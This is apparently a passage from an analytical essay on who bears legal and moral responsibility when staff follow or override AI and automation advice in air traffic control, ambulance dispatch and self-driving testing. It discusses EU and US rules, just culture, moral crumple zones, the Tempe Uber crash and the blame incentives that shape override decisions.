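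An agency can avoid these duties in two ways, one of which is to run a pilot programme. The programme is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. People affected should be able to opt out when possible, which is hard to arrange for passengers whose flights share the same airspace. The FAA's first weeks with SMART around Washington might have met these conditions, but a tool in use at all 22 en route centres would be hard to describe as limited in scale.

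The other way is a waiver, which the chief AI officer can grant for a specific system after finding in writing that meeting a requirement would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report it to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary, as far as the law allows. Representative Ocasio-Cortez and her colleagues asked the FAA for any such determination about SMART.

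Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices. They must safely stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a passenger can't sue an agency for breaking it. Enforcement depends on OMB, Congress and public pressure.

### Honest mistakes and criminal courts

Neither the AI Act nor the memorandum specifies who pays for an injury or whether an employee goes to prison. In European aviation, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) partly addresses these questions, and it made just culture a legal principle. It requires pilots, controllers and others to report dangerous events within 72 hours, and protects them to encourage reporting.

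An employer may not penalise staff for what they report, and authorities may not use the reports against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. The protection also covers people mentioned in a report. It doesn't cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

Following bad advice from software would rarely be that serious. The regulation's definition of just culture protects staff whose decisions are "commensurate with their experience and training", so an employer who never explained a tool's weaknesses can't reasonably expect staff to have spotted them. Better training therefore protects passengers but also holds controllers to a higher standard.

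The protection is much weaker in court. Countries must refrain from bringing proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learn about only through a report, but national criminal law can override this rule. The rule may not apply after a collision, since the authorities don't need a report to learn of it. The regulation also doesn't stop victims from bringing civil claims. Countries may extend the ban on using reports to cover civil and criminal trials, but they don't have to. The regulation would not have guaranteed the Japanese controllers' acquittal if the same near miss had happened in Europe.

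The principle has also been hard to apply inside companies. The European Commission reviewed the regulation five years after it entered into force and found that the regulation had increased reporting but that its just-culture provisions had caused difficulties.

Railway staff have less protection. The European Union Agency for Railways has published a declaration on just culture, but it isn't legally binding and doesn't overrule national courts (ERA, 2022). The agency's website also has a model prosecution policy for aviation and rail, which proposes that prosecutors should not charge people for honest mistakes where national criminal law allows this (ERA, 2022). The aviation regulation doesn't cover emergency dispatchers either.

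### When the software is defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI and cloud software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software alone was a product.

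Proving a defect in complex software is difficult, so the new directive helps claimants. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A breach of Article 14 might count as such a failure once that article applies. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

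For advisory software, the most important provision is that a manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced because someone else, such as a dispatcher, also contributed to the harm. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the compensation from the dispatcher's employer, but the victim doesn't have to wait for them to settle that.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover delay alone, so it won't help passengers stranded on a platform because of a dispatching tool.

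Claims against the organisation that used the software usually depend on fault under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier by giving claimants access to evidence and, in some cases, presuming that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

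The withdrawal matters less for recommendations than for automatic decisions, though supporters of the proposal thought it left a serious gap. The proposal's preamble excluded harm from a human decision in which AI had only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that a victim could trace such harm to a person's act as easily as if no AI had been involved. That seems too optimistic, because the victim may need to know what was on the screen to show that the person was at fault.

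### One bad recommendation

Suppose that in March 2028 a public ambulance service in an EU country has one free ambulance and two waiting patients. In January it bought ranking software that was new on the market. The software ranks a woman with a fever ahead of a man with back pain. After it calculates the scores, a nurse adds to the man's notes that he fainted twice, but the software doesn't update his score, and the screen doesn't show how old the score is. The dispatcher could open the notes but follows the ranking without doing so. The man is bleeding internally. His ambulance arrives 25 minutes later than it could have, and he survives with a permanent brain injury.

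| Who acts | Against whom | What they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Software company | A defect, the injury, and that the defect caused it |
| Patient | Ambulance service | Usually fault, such as poor training, and that it caused the injury |
| Prosecutor | Dispatcher or manager | Criminal negligence and causation, to the criminal standard |
| AI regulator | Software company or ambulance service | A breach of Article 14 or 26, with no need to show injury |

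The old score is good evidence of a defect. The company might answer that its manual told users to refresh the ranking after any change, but that defence is weak if busy dispatchers could be expected to forget and the screen showed no reminder.

Causation is harder to prove, because the patient has to show that the old score changed the dispatcher's choice. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers who couldn't see the ranking still chose its first patient 54% of the time. The company could use a figure like that to argue that this dispatcher would have sent the ambulance to the woman anyway. The dispatcher's evidence would matter a great deal but might be awkward to give, because a dispatcher who says "I would have chosen him, but I trusted the score" helps the patient's case against the company but also admits to setting aside a correct judgement.

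The patient must then show that an earlier ambulance would have prevented the injury. Suppose that 50 in 100 such patients suffer brain injury when the ambulance is this late, and 30 in 100 do when it is prompt. The delay then accounts for

$$\frac{50-30}{50} = 40\%$$

of the injuries among late patients. A court that asks whether the delay was more likely than not to have caused this man's injury would reject his claim, and every similar one, although the delay harmed 20 people in every 100. Some countries, including France, can compensate a patient for the lost chance instead. The new directive lets courts presume causation in technically difficult cases, but the patient must still show that it is likely.

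To defend itself, the ambulance service would want records showing that it taught dispatchers about old scores, gave them time to read the notes and acted on earlier complaints. If it had heard of the problem in February and done nothing, the patient's case would be much stronger. The patient generally has three years to bring a product claim, but the service may lawfully delete its automatic logs after six months unless another law requires it to keep them. If the patient spends his first seven months in rehabilitation, the best evidence could be gone by the time he leaves.

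The employer would normally pay any civil damages the dispatcher owed. A prosecutor would have to show that a careful dispatcher in the same position would have opened the notes. The dispatcher could answer that colleagues worked the same way, that nobody had mentioned the problem in training, or that four other calls were waiting. A manager who knew about the problem would find it harder to explain why the ranking was still on.

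If the company had first sold this model in 2025 and not significantly changed it since, the 1985 directive would govern the claim against the company, and neither the company nor the public ambulance service would have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties until August 2030.

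## Who should answer for the outcome: competing accounts

A patient whose ambulance comes late because of an out-of-date score can sue several people, but the law doesn't settle who deserves the blame. Philosophers, social scientists and aviation bodies disagree about who should answer for the outcome in such cases, and some want this decided before anyone is hurt.

### The person with the final say

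Traditionally, whoever has final authority over a decision answers for it. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and the "final authority" on it. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), courts have consistently upheld this, although software now controls most of a typical flight.

The best argument for holding the person who makes the decision accountable is that it makes responsibility clear. When several people share a duty, each may assume that another has done the checking. A person who knows in advance that the decision is theirs has a reason to check, and often has the latest information. For example, a dispatcher may be the only person who can open a patient's notes just before an ambulance leaves.

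However, a dispatcher with four calls waiting may have the authority to read every note but not the time. The rule also gives the software company little reason to improve its screen if the dispatcher always takes the blame.

Defenders can reply by limiting what the person in charge has to answer for. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1*, a NASA analysis (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025), uses aircraft maintenance as an example. The pilot must make sure a licensed mechanic has signed the logbook, but doesn't inspect the work. The mechanic answers for the work, the airline for hiring and training, and the regulator for licensing. On that model, the dispatcher would answer for using the screen properly and the company for what the screen showed. This version is more plausible, but it gives up the idea that one person answers for the whole outcome.

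### The moral crumple zone

Elish doubts that blame spreads along the chain in practice. Her term "moral crumple zone" describes cases where the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, while the technology's reputation stays intact. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The automatic system shut the reactor down as designed, but a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Control-room staff had no direct gauge of the water level, and an indirect reading misled them into thinking there was too much. They switched off emergency pumps that the system had started, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Early news coverage blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged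 pipe that started the trouble.

Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the wings stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its readings, so the stall warning stopped. It came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. American news reports focused on the pilots, even though Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

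One objection to Elish's argument is that the staff made serious mistakes. The Air France pilots had more than four minutes to recover from a stall, which is a basic skill. Elish accepts that staff contributed to both accidents, but argues that the design made their mistakes more likely, and that calling the cause "human error" usually leaves out the people who designed the system.

A more difficult problem is that Elish doesn't specify how little control a person must have before blaming them becomes unfair. Not every accident produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display wrongly indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians gave another. The press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians couldn't have seen the fault, and that investigators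 had months to find it before the accidents became widely known. Officials who comment within days of a crash don't have that much time to investigate.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 45 miles per hour, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

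The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the driver, Vasquez, instead. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

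Vasquez deserves blame only if she had enough control over the outcome. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers about 370 feet in that time, and a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard can stop in about 200 feet. A person might have seen Herzberg later than the sensors did, but the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. So Vasquez had the time and the means to act, unlike the staff at Three Mile Island, who lacked the information they needed.

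The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. But it also called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention when automation seems reliable. Uber had not done enough to counter this, and had weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had reduced the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

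Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports both sides' arguments. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because a crash was only a matter of time with nobody else in the car.

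The two sides also disagreed about which phone she was looking at. Police said she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If they were right, the company's own system helped to distract her. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. She pleaded guilty, so no jury decided the question.

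The Tempe crash fits only part of Elish's account. Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition suggests, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But it was unfair that she was the only person to face criminal punishment for a crash that Uber had made more likely. Prosecutors can decide that a company's failings don't amount to a crime, but a Swiss court convicted managers after the Überlingen collision, which shows that people can be convicted even if they were not present.

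### When nobody seems responsible

Some philosophers worry about the opposite problem, a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. For example, a model might rank a patient too low because of a pattern in its data that its engineers could not have foreseen, and the dispatcher might have no reason to doubt the ranking. The patient would then be harmed even though everyone acted reasonably.

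Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer designers a way to avoid such gaps. They took the idea of meaningful human control from the debate about autonomous weapons and set out two necessary conditions, summarised in the abstract of *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*:

- **Tracking:** the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
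- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

The strength of this account is that it judges control by whether the software and the people using it respond to the relevant considerations, not by whether someone presses a button. A dispatcher who clicks "accept" a hundred times an hour has little control if neither the software nor the dispatcher takes account of drivers' hours. TCAS leaves pilots almost nothing to decide, but it may still be under meaningful human control, because its designers built it to prevent collisions and it responds to the aircraft around it. On this account, what the override rule calls an omitted consideration is something the software can't track, so the person on duty has to track it instead.

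The tracing condition seems too easy to meet. If one human is enough, Vasquez meets it for the Tempe crash, and so does anyone who clicks "accept" on a recommendation. The natural reply is that tracing must lead to someone who could really control the system and can fairly bear moral responsibility for it. For Tempe, tracing would also lead to whoever at Uber switched off the emergency braking. The case had no responsibility gap, because several people were responsible and prosecutors charged one of them.

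The tracking condition raises the question of whose reasons count. Seattle's emergency callers neither design nor deploy the software that may steer them to a nurse line. A defender of the condition could answer that a fire department's moral reasons include its duties to callers. They do, but somebody still has to check that the software serves those duties and not just the wish to conserve ambulances. Veluwenkamp also thinks current uses of the term are ambiguous.

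For advisory tools, it may be better to accept that some harms are nobody's fault than to search for someone to blame. Even then, a harmed patient may have a product liability claim against the manufacturer, and the ambulance service still has to explain its choice of software.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in a 2022 paper that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. People can't provide the required oversight, he argued, so the rules make flawed software look acceptable. An agency can defend a bad tool by pointing to the employee who reviews its output, and blame that employee when something goes wrong.

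Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, cite Green's warning about the illusion of control. They think the most serious danger is oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. Unlike Green, they try to improve oversight by specifying who does what.

The Swedish ambulance trial gives Green some support, because many of the dispatchers' overrides seem to have been mistakes. But the dispatchers had already set aside cases in which something outside the score mattered. People may be poor at second-guessing a calculation and still be good at supplying facts that it left out. An oversight rule that required staff only to supply those facts would be easier to defend than one that required them to catch every error.

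Green would instead put the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would get to review the case. In Seattle, this would have meant testing the prompts and publishing the results before relying on dispatchers' "ultimate authority". Dispatchers would still be needed, because a review held months earlier can't cover what a caller has just said. But if the agency had assigned them a task that its own tests showed people couldn't do, the agency should answer for the result.

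### Which mistakes draw the blame?

Staff may choose the decision that is safest for themselves. Let $q$ be the chance that the advice is wrong. If $H_F$ is the harm from following wrong advice and $H_R$ the harm from rejecting right advice, an override is better for the public when

$$q\,H_F > (1-q)\,H_R$$

An operator who cares only about blame replaces the two harms with two penalties, $B_F$ and $B_R$, and overrides when

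$$q\,B_F > (1-q)\,B_R$$

Suppose that following wrong advice does four times as much harm as rejecting right advice. An override is then justified when $q$ is above 20%. In the earlier example, a suspicious operator was right 27% of the time, so this operator should override. But if both mistakes carry the same penalty, overriding is safer for the operator only when $q$ is above 50%. Equal penalties therefore push the operator towards following the advice. The operator has no selfish reason to override if the employer never penalises following, and has one at the slightest doubt if the employer never penalises overriding.

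One solution is to make the penalties proportional to the harms, but few employers could calculate such penalties. A just culture is simpler because it penalizes neither kind of honest mistake, so fear of blame gives the operator no reason to prefer one decision over the other.

Controllers expect to be blamed more heavily when they override advice. *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a conference paper by IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, describes a hypothetical case in which a controller rejects advice they believe is wrong and two aircraft still come too close. The paper assumes the controller would almost certainly be liable, but gives no cases or figures to support this.

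The expectation has a plausible explanation. When an override goes badly, the log contains the rejected advice, and an investigator can easily treat it as the right answer. When an operator follows bad advice, the investigator has to work out what the operator should have done instead. An override that prevents an accident may leave no incident to investigate.

The accidents don't show such a clear pattern:

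| Accident | What staff did | Who got most of the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Switched off pumps that the automatic system had started | Control-room staff, in early news coverage |
| Therac-25 | Relied on a false display and gave another dose | Manufacturer |
| Tempe | Failed to take over from the software | Safety driver |

Three Mile Island fits the controllers' fear, but Tempe is closer to the opposite, because the court punished Vasquez for failing to intervene. But she wasn't accepting or rejecting a recommendation, so her case is only indirect evidence. In Japan, prosecutors charged the controllers but not the captain who disobeyed TCAS. In these few cases, blame seems to depend less on whether people followed the machine than on whether, in hindsight, they could have seen the error. Elish chose her examples to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how often each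 kind of mistake leads to punishment.

### Deciding before the accident

ALIAS, a European research project on liability and automation in air traffic, proposed examining these questions during design. Its method, the "legal case", sets out who might be liable if a system fails and what the organisations involved could do about it in advance. It is similar to a safety case, which sets out the evidence that a system is safe.

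A 2012 paper by Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues, who worked on these questions, gives an idea of what such an analysis has to cover. IFATCA summarises four tasks from it:

1. Identify the responsibilities of staff and of automated tools.
2. Decide how well each task should be done.
3. Allow for different kinds of error, from unintentional rule-breaking to deliberate violations.
4. Specify suitable penalties, or incentives for safety.

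For a tool that advises air traffic controllers on conflicts between aircraft, the supplier might answer for whether a recommended turn keeps the two aircraft five miles apart. The controller might answer for checking whether the turn brings a third aircraft too close, but only if the advice arrives at least two minutes before the conflict. With 20 seconds left, the controller can't do that check reliably, so either the supplier would have to build it into the software or the employer would have to accept the risk. Everyone would know who was responsible for what before the tool went into use.

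Suppliers have an interest in saying that a task is the controller's job, and they may have better lawyers. Involving controllers in the analysis and publishing it would help counter this.

A legal case could remove the lopsided incentive if the fourth task treated a reasonable override and a reasonable acceptance alike, but nothing in the list guarantees that. The analysis also can't bind a criminal court, although it could show a judge what everyone expected of the controller at the time.

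### The controllers' own policy

IFATCA's existing policy is that AI should support controllers' decisions and never replace them. It also calls for a controller's responsibility to fall as the level of automation rises and the ability to intervene shrinks. Under the policy, controllers should not answer for incidents caused by wrong data they couldn't check, or for a loss of separation that results from an automated system's advice.

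The last of these protections would make the lopsided incentive worse if employers and courts adopted it alone. A controller would be protected when following advice but not when rejecting it, so $B_F$ in the formula would be zero and $B_R$ would not. IFATCA recognises the problem but doesn't fix it. Its 2025 proposal would add requirements that controllers know their duties and that accountability for decisions be "clearly delineated", but an employer could meet these by stating clearly that controllers bear the full risk of every override.

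A better policy would protect any decision to accept or reject a recommendation that a competent controller could reasonably have made with the same information and time. It would still allow punishment for a controller who accepted a recommended turn towards an aircraft in plain view, or who rejected all recommendations on principle.

The rule about falling responsibility also needs a way to measure the ability to intervene. The measure should include how long the controller has, what the screen shows and how many other aircraft need attention, because having an override button does not guarantee that a controller can intervene in practice. IFATCA adds that controllers should be free not to use a tool until liability is settled. That gives employers a strong reason to settle it, but a controller who declines a useful tool may also face questions after an accident.

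### NASA: accountability without a controller

Lacher and colleagues consider aircraft that would keep themselves apart automatically, with no pilot or controller as a backup. They define responsibility as the obligation to carry out a task and authority as the right to make decisions, and they distinguish both from accountability. A company can delegate responsibility and authority to software, but not accountability.

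Lacher and colleagues expect accountability for keeping aircraft apart to move from pilots and controllers to the companies that run the flights, and potentially to firms that supply them with traffic information. Those companies would answer to the regulator for meeting a defined standard of performance. They call this explicit accountability because it is written into laws, regulations or contracts. Implicit accountability comes from training, custom and colleagues' expectations of each other. They think people tolerate its vagueness in human decisions but probably won't in automated ones.

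They also warn against calling accountability "shared" when nobody has divided the task finely enough. If a manager and a controller share accountability for a reroute, each may assume the other has checked the weather, and after an accident the less powerful of the two may become the scapegoat. If the task were divided, one person would answer for the forecast and another for the number of aircraft in the sector.

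This plan would remove the lopsided incentive for the flights it covers, because nobody on duty would accept or reject each manoeuvre. It wouldn't remove it for controllers who work alongside those flights. According to the paper, automated aircraft are expected to share airspace with ordinary ones, and air traffic control may have to intervene if an automated aircraft fails to stay clear. A controller could then have seconds to fix a problem caused by somebody else's software, and could take the blame as the crumple zone. To prevent that, regulators would have to specify what the controller must do in these cases, and take account of the time available when judging the attempt.

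The paper also relies on just-culture investigations to work out who should answer when human roles are vague, and it treats liability as a separate matter for the courts. That distinction is useful to a regulator, but it would do little for the Japanese controllers who were convicted.

### Accept, override or modify

Gaube and colleagues' framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight, has three layers. People in the real-time layer deal with individual outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns and repair the software, and those in the compliance layer check that the organisation follows the rules. They tested the framework by filling in a template for four kinds of work, including air traffic control. In their hiring example, they found that two people were responsible for oversight and each might leave it to the other.

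In the air traffic example, a controller can accept a recommendation, override it or modify it, for instance by changing a recommended 15-degree turn to 20 degrees. The controller can also ask a pilot, colleague or supervisor to verify it, temporarily disable part of the software, or refer the problem to technical staff. These options reduce the pressure on the controller to choose between obeying the recommendation and defying it.

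The example is less clear about who may switch the software off. One passage gives both controllers and supervisors the authority to disable malfunctioning systems, while another assigns decisions about activation to supervisors. A control centre would need to settle this. One sensible rule would let controllers immediately disable the advice for their own sector, but allow only supervisors to turn it back on or disable it for the whole room.

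The logs would record every action controllers take, along with their conversations with pilots and supervisors. They would also record the software's intermediate steps, such as the wind estimates behind a predicted flight path. Engineers could then find out whether bad advice came from a wrong wind estimate, and look for patterns in which recommendations controllers accepted and rejected. This would make it harder to blame the controller simply because nobody can reconstruct what the software did.

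But the framework has no rule about what happens to the controller afterwards, so it doesn't remove the lopsided incentive by itself. More detailed logs could even make it worse if managers examined every override and ignored acceptances. The general template includes the reasons for staff decisions, while the air traffic example lists only actions and conversations. Controllers can't write a paragraph about each aircraft, but they could mark a reason with one tap, such as "third aircraft" or "pilot unable", and add details once traffic eases. As with SMART, the same requirements should apply to acceptances as to overrides.
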